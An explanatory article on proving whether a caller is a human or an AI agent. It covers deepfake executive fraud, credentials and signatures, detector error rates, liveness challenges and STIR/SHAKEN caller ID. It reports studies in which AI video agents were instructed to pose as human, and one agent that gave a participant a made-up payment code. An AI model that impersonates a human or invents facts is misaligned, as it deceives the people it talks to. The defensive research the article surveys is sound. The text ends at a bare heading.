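# Proving who is human and who is an AI agent in live calls and messages

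## What a caller can be asked to prove

Authentication means checking a party's claim about who or what it is. In calls and chats, people have mostly done this by recognising a voice, a face or a way of writing. Software can now imitate all three. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, also make honest calls and send honest messages for their users. Someone who answers a call may therefore need to know whether the other party is a person, which person or agent it is, and whether anyone has authorised its request.

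The best-known fraud of this kind struck Arup, a British engineering and design firm, in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. Police said the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to imitate everyone else in the meeting (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee had doubts but put them aside. According to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024), he then sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

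The fakes in the Arup fraud may not have conversed with the employee they deceived. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes what appears to be the same case, though it does not name the company. The police believed the meeting was a recording, with no interaction between the employee and the fraudsters, who ended it on a pretext and sent their payment instructions by instant message. Nobody broke into Arup's computers. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He later tried to make a real-time fake of himself with open-source software, which took him about 45 minutes, but the result did not convince him much.

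Larger cases have followed. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million to a scam in which its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges, not yet tested in court, against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud on companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", and ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes it as AI that imitated executives and lawyers.

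It is harder to say how common such frauds are. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists roughly 1.01 million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses were AI-related. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The category nearest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to get a payment out of a company. It had 135 AI-related complaints with losses of $30 million, about one per cent of the category's total losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, where a cloned voice may imitate a relative in trouble.

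These numbers could be too high or too low. "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI, so a worthless "AI trading" scheme could count even if its promoters used no AI. Victims who never suspected AI are not counted. The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment-scam losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be right, but the same gap would appear if most of those scams used no AI. The figures also don't show a trend, because the bureau did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

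### Seven claims

The Arup employee needed to know whether he was dealing with the chief financial officer and whether that officer could order these payments. Confirming that the face on the screen was not synthetic would have answered neither question. People often confuse seven claims that a party to a call or chat might make, even though none of them implies the next.

1. *I control this number.* Control can change hands. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a mobile provider to move the victim's phone service to a device in the criminal's possession. The FBI received 971 complaints of this in 2025. The number is the same and the contact is not.
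2. *I am the same contact as before.* A cousin writes from the account she has always used and passes on a video of a politician. She is the same contact, but somebody else made the video.
3. *This audio or video came from this source.* A record may show that a particular phone captured a clip. The phone could have been filming a screen on which a synthetic face was talking, with no human speaker anywhere.
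4. *I am a human.* The FBI describes investment scams that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run with trafficked people as forced labour. Those workers are human and would pass any fair test of it. They are not the people they pretend to be.
5. *I am this named human.* A patient can prove who she is at the start of a call and then let an assistant do the talking. The clinic knows her name and still has no idea what software it is dealing with.
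6. *I am this AI agent.* A clinic may establish that the caller is a certain company's booking assistant. It has not learned that any patient asked for the call.
7. *I may do this thing for this principal.* A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

The last claim is authorisation, or permission to do a particular thing. It applies to people as much as to software, since a genuine chief financial officer may not be allowed to send HK$200 million on one signature. A caller's identity also doesn't imply that the call comes from a known number, because the same officer might ring from a hotel telephone.

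For AI agents, the gap between the sixth and seventh claims is wide. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that "the identity of an AI" can mean: the trained model; the agent, which is a model set up with particular instructions and tools; the currently running copy of the agent; and the authority a principal has delegated to it. One agent configuration can run as thousands of copies at once, each perhaps working for a different person. Knowing which agent is calling also gives limited assurance about how it will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Many organisations cannot tell their own agents apart. The paper cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents to use a service. When several agents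 use the same key, it cannot be used to identify which of them acted.

Personhood credentials and agent IDs each address one item on the list. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An agent ID identifies an AI agent and provides checkable facts about the agent and whoever is responsible for it.

### Signatures, certificates and credentials

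Most of the stronger proofs rely on digital signatures. A person, company or program generates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly make a signature that passes. But a successful check shows only that something with access to the secret key signed the message. A thief who has unlocked the owner's phone can produce an equally valid signature, and so can an AI agent to which the owner has given the key.

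A public key is only a long number, so the person checking it also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular name. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the site named in the address bar. But a fraudster can register a similar-looking address and get a valid certificate for it, so a certificate doesn't show that its holder is honest.

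A credential lets a caller prove facts other than a name, such as a job, a qualification or an age. Say a hospital signs a statement that a nurse is on its staff. The hospital is the issuer and the nurse is the holder. When she rings a pharmacy and presents the credential, the pharmacy is the verifier. It can check the hospital's signature without ringing the hospital, but it has to trust that the hospital checked the statement before signing it. It also has to find out whether the statement is still true, because a nurse who resigned last week may still have the credential on her phone. Issuers therefore need some way to revoke credentials.

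Because files are easy to copy, a credential often contains the holder's public key, and the holder proves at the time of use that she has the matching secret key. The link between a credential and the party now speaking or typing is called its binding. It can be weak even when every signature is valid, because the proof covers only possession of the key.

### Replay and relay

If the pharmacy accepted a signature on the fixed words "I am a nurse at this hospital", anyone who had recorded that signature could present it again, which is called a replay. The standard remedy is for the verifier to send a challenge, which is a fresh random number *r*. The holder returns *s* = Sign(secret key, *r*), and the verifier accepts only if Verify(public key, *r*, *s*) succeeds. If *r* is 128 bits long and an eavesdropper has stored *n* earlier exchanges, the chance that any of them matches the new challenge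 is at most *n*/2¹²⁸. For a trillion recordings, that is about 3 in 10²⁷.

If the police account is right, the fraudsters prepared all the fabricated footage for the Arup meeting beforehand, so, as with a replay, they had no recorded reply to a question they had not foreseen. The Hong Kong Government recommends testing people on calls in this way, by asking them to turn their head or by using the conversation itself. A fake that responds in real time is harder to detect with these tests.

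An attacker can get round a fresh challenge by relaying it to someone who can answer it. For example, a fraudster calls a bank posing as a customer while on another line to the real customer, posing as the bank. The bank sends a one-time code to the customer's phone. The fraudster asks her to read it out "for security" and repeats it to the bank. The code is new and the customer read it from her own phone, but this doesn't prove that she is the person talking to the bank. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with $359.7 million in losses, and refers readers to its warning about criminals who pose as bank support staff. It does not say how many of those takeovers depended on a relayed code.

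Relay is less useful to an attacker if the holder signs the transaction details, such as the amount and the payee, together with the random number. A relayed answer is then valid only for that payment. This protection works only if the holder's device displays the details correctly and the holder reads them. Adding more randomness does not help against relay.

### Who can vouch for what

The three common channels differ in who can know anything about the caller. On an ordinary phone call, the caller's carrier is best placed because it knows which customer's line placed the call and can know whether that customer has a right to the displayed number. Later carriers depend on the information the first one passes to them. None of the carriers knows who is holding the phone or whether the voice is synthetic.

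A video meeting service can identify which account joined. If staff log in through their employer's system, the employer can vouch that the account belongs to a particular employee. Nobody vouches for a guest who follows a link and types in a name. The video may not come from a camera, because software can feed video into a meeting as if it were a webcam. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026) describes a third-party "Verified Human" badge that appears when three images match: one from the participant's earlier registration at an iris-scanning device, a fresh scan of the face, and a frame of the meeting video. The badge does not establish that the participant is, for example, the company's chief financial officer. About 18 million people had registered, a small fraction of Zoom's users.

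In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the devices of the people in the conversation can read the messages, so the provider cannot confirm their content. The provider typically tells each device which public key belongs to which account, and the devices can detect if a contact's key later changes. Two people who compare keys in person no longer have to trust the provider to match keys to accounts. Neither the provider nor the encryption can establish whether a person or an AI agent wrote the text.

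Verifying a person on one channel does not verify messages sent on another. The Arup fraudsters began by email, moved to video and finished by instant message. A reliable check on the people in the video meeting would not have covered the payment instructions that came later.

### Three test cases

In the *finance officer* case, a "chief financial officer" appears on video and asks an employee to make an urgent payment. The employee needs proof of the fifth and seventh claims, that the caller is a particular named human and has authority for this transfer. Proof of the fourth claim helps little, because a human impostor can supply it. If the company confirms every large payment through a channel the caller did not choose, it might not need to establish who was on the call. The Arup employee did roughly this by calling head office, but only after sending the money.

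In the *clinic call*, an AI agent phones a clinic to rebook its user's appointment. A test for being human would turn away this legitimate caller. The receptionist needs evidence that the patient asked for the change. Without it, anyone with a voice agent could cancel a stranger's operation or find out that the stranger is a patient there. The patient's permission should also be narrow, so that an agent allowed to move an appointment is not also allowed to hear test results. If the agent hands the job to a second agent, the permission should not grow; Otsuka and colleagues state that each step of delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions.

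In the *approval request*, an agent messages its user for permission to pay for something. The user needs to know that the message comes from her own agent and that the amount and payee on her screen are the ones the agent will use. Whoever releases the money needs to know that she approved this particular payment, and that the approval did not come from the agent or from someone who had picked up her phone. Relay is a danger here too, because an attacker who can alter the request can show her a £20 grocery order and attach her approval to a different payment.

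## Judging by face, voice and live challenges

When a caller has no credential to show, the other party can only look, listen and ask questions. How well this works now depends on the channel. In text chat, people do worse than chance at picking out a well-instructed AI. On video, most people in a study from the first half of 2026 noticed the AI within seconds, but a system announced that October may have changed this.

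### Text chat

The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person through conversation. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it in its original three-party form and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a language model at the same time, knowing that one was an AI, and after five minutes had to choose the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was 56%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the humans it competed with. The rate for ELIZA, a rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%.

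These results depended on a "persona" prompt, which told the model to play a particular type of character. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. These lower scores offer little reassurance because anyone planning a deception can write such a prompt. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, which included a replication with 15-minute chats. Undergraduates did slightly better than participants from an online panel, possibly because they could quiz each other about their campus. Both models are now old, so the figures probably understate what current models could do.

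*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports an earlier two-party test in which judges talked to one partner for five minutes and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human only 67% of the time, so people who suspect a machine also reject many humans.

### Video calls

In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 online recruits into video calls with AI agents. The calls averaged about 11 minutes. Every agent combined a language model, a synthetic voice and a stock face from Tavus or HeyGen, two companies that sell video avatars. The researchers told the agents to present themselves as human and did not warn the participants. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants reported realising within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, another 15% reported realising within a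 minute, and two people (1%) never realised.

The exact times may be inaccurate. The researchers asked how long it had taken to realise that the partner was an AI, which revealed that it was one, and people may not like to admit that software fooled them for ten minutes. But participants could name what had tipped them off, most often unnatural movement, followed by tone of voice and facial expressions. The agents also took an average of 3.79 seconds to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second for people talking face to face. One agent told its partner not to hang up and gave them a made-up code for claiming the study payment. Two others abruptly switched languages, one to Spanish and the other to German.

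Much of the delay arises because these systems chain several programs together. One transcribes the person's speech, a language model writes a reply, and others turn the reply into a voice and a moving face. Each handoff takes time and loses information, such as the speaker's tone. Tavus' company announcement *Griffin* (1 October 2026) describes a single model that takes in and produces live video. It keeps listening while it talks, so it can nod along or interrupt. After a one-minute call, 48% of participants believed they had spoken to a real person, compared with at most 2% for earlier systems.

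*首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that 26 of 54 people (48%) took Griffin for a human, compared with 2.4% for Tavus's previous system under the same procedure. Griffin still responds more slowly than a person, and only a small group of testers has access to it.

Tavus ran the study on its own product. With 54 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from roughly 35% to 61%, but sampling error still can't explain a jump from 2% to 48%.

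The two video studies differ in several ways, but the technology is the more likely cause of their different results. Barrington and colleagues tested 143 combinations of faces, voices and language models, none of which worked like Griffin. Call length probably doesn't explain much, even though a minute gives people less time to notice something odd. Only 4.5% of the DeepSpeak participants reported still being unaware after one minute, which is close to Tavus's 2.4% for its older system.

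Tavus describes Griffin as the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test. This test is looser than the one Jones and Bergen ran, because Tavus's participants did not compare the model with a human. The right comparison for the 48% is the share of real people whom participants would accept as human after a minute on video. That share was 67% in text chat and may well be higher on video. A one-minute call is also weak evidence about an eleven-minute call or a listener who is already suspicious.

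### Detectors and false alarms

Barrington and colleagues also ran existing detection software on their recordings. A detector scores each recording, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but causes more false alarms. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

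The best text detector had an equal error rate of 8%, the best audio detector 23% and the best video detector 33%. These rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. The text detector's rate was 8% on agents with HeyGen faces but 23% on those with Tavus faces. An equal error rate also assumes that the detector's threshold is right for the fakes being tested. The best audio detector classified only 60% of the HeyGen recordings correctly, probably because its built-in threshold did not suit them.

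A 23% error rate may sound tolerable, but it is a serious problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank runs such a detector on 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake. The detector flags 77 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 23% of the 99,900 genuine calls, which is about 22,977. Of the 23,054 alarms, 77 are true, or about one in 300. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls that it flags, then:

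P(fake | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With an 8% error rate, one alarm in 88 would be true.

Detectors help more when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a detector has a 23% error rate on both real and fake calls, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, whatever the odds were before. Suppose that one in ten unexpected video calls in which a "chief financial officer" demands a secret transfer is fake. An alarm raises the chance of a fake from 10% to about 27%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 3%, which is still far too high for a transfer of HK$200 million.

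A correct alarm can mislead too, since an honest agent like the one in the clinic call also has a synthetic voice.

Meeting services are adding deepfake detectors. Since April 2026, Zoom has let apps receive individual participants' live audio and video and pass them to detection models. In October, Microsoft was planning to add warnings from outside detection companies to Teams meetings the following month, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors*. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has built a prototype that runs on a powerful laptop, so that confidential meetings need not pass through anyone else's server. The software displays a probability that the meeting is fake, according to Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences*. Martin Steinebach, who leads the work, says the person in the meeting must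 then ask specific questions or call back on a different channel.

### What compression removes

Calling software compresses sound and video to save bandwidth, which removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. Steinebach adds that blur filters, changes in lighting and a fluctuating connection produce oddities that a detector must learn to ignore.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports how much heavier compression weakens detectors of fake video. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC of three published detectors fell by 0.128, 0.132 and 0.219 when compression in H.264, a common video format, went from moderate to heavy. Training detectors on realistically compressed video recovered some of the loss. The fakes came from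 an older generation of software, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

Detectors of cloned voices have the same trouble. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues built a dataset of about 600 hours by sending speech through Zoom and other platforms and pairing the result with the original audio. They report that existing methods struggle with the changes these platforms make to speech, including noise suppression and compression.

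In a smaller experiment, *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a simple detector on 36 measured features of a voice. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test audio had gone through different compression. A version using only four features, all describing the first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract), rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The other 32 features therefore helped only on clean recordings.

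Neural codecs compress speech into a short code, and a neural network rebuilds the sound at the other end, so even a genuine speaker's voice reaches the listener as the output of a model. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that detectors perform much worse on such audio. Some had learned to treat traces of these codecs as a sign of fakery, and they flagged more real speech as fake. If calling services adopt neural codecs widely, asking whether a voice is synthetic will no longer be useful.

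### Asking the caller to do something

The detectors above passively analyze the call, while a live challenge also asks the caller to do something they could not have predicted. Software picks a random action, such as turning the head or covering the nose, and shows it to the caller with a time limit. It then checks the video to confirm that the caller performed the action and looks for signs of damage to the picture during it.

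When a caller is asked to turn their head or pass a hand in front of their face, how the image looks matters more than whether they comply. In a real-time face swap, software replaces the fraudster's face with someone else's, and a "virtual camera" feeds the result into the call. The fraudster can turn his head when asked, and the false face turns with him. But the swap may flicker at its edges, drift at steep angles or smear when a hand passes in front of it.

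GOTCHA, which Mittal, Hegde and Memon published in 2024, was an early system of this kind. Its evidence came from recordings of 47 people and face-swapping software from about 2022, according to Firc, Drtil and colleagues in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (October 2026). Their own study tested live sessions against two newer tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions.

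A detector that had never seen either tool separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while people held still. Averaged over the actions, its AUC rose to 0.988. The kind of action made a difference, as these AUC figures from Firc and colleagues show:

| Requested action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
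| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two constraints at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning the head looks best overall, though with six people most of these differences could be chance. The clearest difference is that FaceFusion was harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they held still. The researchers had switched on FaceFusion's optional mask, which keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face. They did not repeat the test with the mask off, so they can't be sure it was the cause. If it was, this would be ordinary engineering, since the mask addresses a known weakness of face swaps.

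Actions also took longer during attacks. The median time to complete one was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Average delay alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732, so it is useful mainly alongside other evidence. Part of the delay came from the virtual camera and from generating the picture, so a faster computer would presumably reduce it. The researchers discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time, without recording how many there were.

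The complete system, combining the detector with the time limits, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. With the same error rates, if 1 call in 1,000 were fake, about one rejection in 115 would be correct. That is better than one in 300, but a bank would still turn away 11% of its honest customers.

### Eyes, light and gaze

Some proposed tests use reactions that people do not consciously control. Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, suggests showing the caller a spot that moves unpredictably and changes in brightness. The eyes follow the movement after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupils respond to the light after about 290. An infrared camera records both. The software rewards a close match between the spot and the eyes, and subtracts a penalty for implausible delays:

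Φ = (*g* − 150)² / 2*σ*₁² + (*p* − 290)² / 2*σ*₂²

Here *g* and *p* are the measured delays of gaze and pupil in milliseconds, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the normal variation in each. A real-time fake adds a rendering delay to both. If *σ*₁ is 20 milliseconds and *σ*₂ is 30, a genuine caller's penalty averages 1. A rendering delay of 25 milliseconds adds about 1.1 to that average, and a delay of 50 adds about 4.5, because the added penalty grows with the square of the delay.

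In Kably's simulations, the AUC was 0.72 with a rendering delay of 25 milliseconds, 0.95 at 50 and nearly perfect from 75. Ten rounds of the test raised the AUC at 25 milliseconds to 0.97. With no rendering delay, the test did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of rounds. The simulations used assumed values and tested no real people or fakes. An ordinary webcam at 30 frames a second takes a picture only every 33 milliseconds, and internet delays vary, so the test would be hard to run over a normal video call. Kably also concedes that the test does not stop a relay, in which a human accomplice watches the spot and the attacker passes on the accomplice's eye movements.

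Gaze can also reveal a face swap without the caller being asked to do anything. The software has access to what the caller's screen is showing, so it can estimate which part of the other person's face the caller is looking at. People look at their partner's face more while listening than while speaking, and face swaps tend to distort this pattern. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, recorded 47 volunteers in conversation and made face-swapped versions of the videos. Using about a minute of video, their system distinguished real from fake with an average accuracy of 82%. Accuracy was 99% against FaceShifter, which works from a single photograph, but 73% against DeepFaceLive, which uses a model built for the face it imitates.

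Even slight glare on glasses ruined the gaze estimates. Kohler and colleagues also warn that the system could wrongly flag people with a squint, or people whose social differences affect where they look. Gesture tests could likewise wrongly flag people whose disabilities make it hard to turn their head or raise a hand.

### A fake with no edited pixels

All these methods assume that software generates the false face. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) considers a humanoid robot with a real person's face and a cloned voice, sitting in front of an ordinary camera. The video would be a real recording of a physical object, so it would have no blending edge to flicker, and changes in lighting would affect the robot's face as they would any other object. The robot would therefore undermine both GOTCHA and SFake, a test that makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs to match.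 A robot that is only a head might still fail if asked to cover its nose.

Chen and Xu tested existing video of a talking robot rather than building such an impostor, and the robot faces available today are plainly not human. They ran six deepfake detectors on the video, with thresholds that flag 5% of real faces in a standard test set. Three detectors flagged at least 97% of the robot frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. Heavier image compression lowered the detection rate, for one detector from almost 100% to 33%.

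The high scores are less reassuring than they seem. When the researchers hid everything but the face, three of the six detectors rated the filmed robot as more fake than a computer-generated video of the same robot. Those detectors seem to have reacted to a face that did not look human, a cue that better robots would remove. A small model designed to spot photographs and masks held up to a camera flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also 14% of frames of real people whose video had been processed similarly. For now, a robot is an expensive way to commit fraud, and a face swap on a graphics card is much easier.

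### Higher costs or a short delay

Defenders of live challenges argue that an imperfect test is still worth using because it makes an attack harder to carry out. A prepared recording, like the one police described in the Hong Kong case, is no longer enough. A fraudster who expects challenges has to run a fake live, with a person or a capable agent behind each call. The gesture results also show that a defender can gain a lot without a better detector, since the rise from 0.878 to 0.988 came with the same software. Steinebach said that, for his team, making deepfakes was almost more work than detecting them.

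The opposing view, that generators will catch up, seems more convincing in the long run. Covering the face is already a less useful test against one free tool. Timing tests depend on a delay that engineers are working to remove for legitimate reasons. Tavus advertises 134 milliseconds from audio to video for a face generator it announced in September 2026. That is above the 75 milliseconds at which Kably's simulated test became nearly perfect, but the margin is too small to rely on for long. Tavus also says that Griffin responds to what people show it. The gesture and gaze studies tested face swaps with a human behind them, so they don't show how such an agent would handle a request to turn its head.

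Defenders have one lasting advantage in being able to choose and change the challenge. To use it, they would have to keep testing their challenges against current tools, as Firc and colleagues recommend. A bank or a meeting service might be able to do that, but few people who answer a phone or join a meeting can. An employee who improvises by asking the finance chief to turn sideways may well expose a crude fake, but a convincing turn of the head does not justify releasing the money.

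## Authenticating the telephone number

Phone companies already use digital signatures on a large scale to check one of the seven claims, control of a number. The US system, STIR/SHAKEN, was a response to robocalls (automated mass calls) and false caller ID, and it predates convincing synthetic voices. About half of calls in a large US sample now arrive with a signature, but many fraudulent calls have valid signatures too.

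### Why caller ID can be forged

To set up a call, the caller's side sends a message containing the number that will appear on the other phone. Peterson and Wendt (2026) explain in *Connected Identity for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR)* that callers can set this to any number they like. Using somebody else's number is called spoofing.

Carriers can't reject every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from, because some of these calls are legitimate. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the example of a business that displays its main number when it calls from a line used only for outgoing calls. Carriers need to know whether the caller has a right to use the displayed number, and usually only the carrier that assigned the number knows that.

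### One call, step by step

Suppose a clinic rings a patient, and each uses a different carrier.

1. The clinic's carrier decides how much it knows about the clinic and the clinic's right to the number.
2. It writes a short token, signs it with its secret key and attaches it to the setup message, along with the address of its certificate.
3. Any carriers in between pass the token along.
4. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved organisation issued it, and checks the signature. It also checks that the numbers and time in the token match the call.
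5. It uses the result, usually with other evidence, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

A simplified token looks like this:

```
{ "attest": "A",
  "orig": { "tn": "12155551212" },
  "dest": { "tn": ["12155551214"] },
  "iat": 1443208345 }
```

The "orig" field contains the caller's number and "dest" the number called. The "iat" field gives the time in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token dates from the evening of 25 September 2015. These fields protect against replay without requiring a random challenge. Someone who copied the token could not use it to call another number, or the same number the next day.

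The "attest" field contains the attestation level, which is the carrier's statement of what it knows:

- **A (full):** the carrier put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with this number.
- **B (partial):** the carrier put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. A carrier may also use C when it cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

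Only A amounts to a claim that the number is not spoofed. A call with a B or C may be perfectly honest.

The clinic's carrier signs the call, so the patient's carrier learns which company vouches for it. The basic token doesn't contain the clinic's name or any description of the voice.

### How many calls arrive signed

The share of calls that arrived signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) puts the share at 42.3%, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts it at 54.8%, the highest the company had seen. The August report gives no reason for the rise. The figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' products, so they may not represent the whole country.

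Signed tokens often get lost on the way because they can only travel over networks that use internet technology, and many carriers still connect to each other through older equipment. A single old link removes the token. If nine in ten links could carry tokens, and the links were independent, a token would survive a call across four links about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Signing is much more common between large carriers than between small ones. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), which summarises data from the telecoms company Transaction Network Services (TNS), 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. The large carriers seem to have stalled, since TNS (2024) also reported 85% for 2023.

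Some of the loss may be deliberate, as trade groups told the FCC that scammers route calls over old links to remove the signatures and make blocking less likely. The FCC also cites an estimate that the originating carrier had signed the call in only about 65% of tracebacks (investigations into where a suspicious call came from).

Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. A bank that refused all unsigned calls would lose many customers.

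### When an A is wrong

In the best-known failure, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI imitation of Joe Biden, then the US president. The signatures were cryptographically valid, but Lingo had not checked that its customer had a right to use the numbers. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on the customer's general assurance that it did.

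The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Data from TNS for the first half of 2025 suggest the problem is worse among smaller carriers. Certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57%.

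An A still has some value. In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. A call with a C was thus about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But A is by far the commonest level, at 33.8% of all calls, against 5.7% for B and 8.0% for C. The share of signed robocalls that had an A was therefore roughly:

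(33.8 × 1.6) / (33.8 × 1.6 + 5.7 × 3.8 + 8.0 × 7.8) ≈ 39%

The ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A, the highest attestation level, to 71% of the calls they signed. A filter that let through every call with an A would therefore not reliably block robocalls.

Honest callers may get a level below A. A clinic might get its number from one company and place its calls through a cheaper one. The second company knows the clinic but has no record of the clinic's right to use the number, so the correct level is B. If the clinic buys its service through a reseller, the company that signs the call may not know the clinic at all. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap" and believes fraudsters exploit it to hide who they are.

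SIM boxes hold many SIM cards and place calls through a mobile network as if they were ordinary phones. GSMA reports that fraudulent calls from them receive an A-level attestation. In some of these cases the attestation may be accurate, since the number displayed does belong to the SIM card.

### What the FCC has proposed

In May 2026 the FCC proposed, among other changes, that a carrier could give an A only if it had good evidence of the customer's right to the number. The carrier might have assigned the number itself, or the customer might present a *delegate certificate*, which the company that assigned the number issues to show who may use it. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not count. The FCC would also ban carriers from selling higher attestation levels and require the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the level, even if that company is a reseller.

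Other proposals to deal with missing signatures would bar carriers from deliberately choosing an old link when a modern one is available. Carriers would also have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet links, except emergency and other public safety calls and calls arriving from abroad at a gateway.

The remaining proposals concern who is allowed to send calls. Carriers already have a general duty to know their customers and the "upstream" companies that pass calls to them. The FCC would require them to collect an upstream company's real business address, its owners' names and copies of the owners' identity documents, then verify the information, monitor the company's traffic and refuse its calls if necessary. A separate plan would require at least a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from ordinary phone customers. Bode (2026) reports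 in *shaken/stir* that sixteen groups have objected to that plan on privacy grounds.

The FCC has adopted limits on direct access to US phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications before they can get US numbers directly. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reports that in November 2026 the regulator also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access.

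Removing bad carriers looks more promising than refining the definition of an A. One analysis that the FCC cites attributes 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers. The FCC's database lists more than 10,000 phone companies. But enforcement has been weak. The body that governs STIR/SHAKEN told FCC staff that the only companies whose signing rights it had permanently withdrawn on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. Carriers also earn money from the calls they accept, including bad ones. Stricter checks on numbers would not stop a fraudster who rents a number legally and then lies about who he is.

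### Adding a name and a reason

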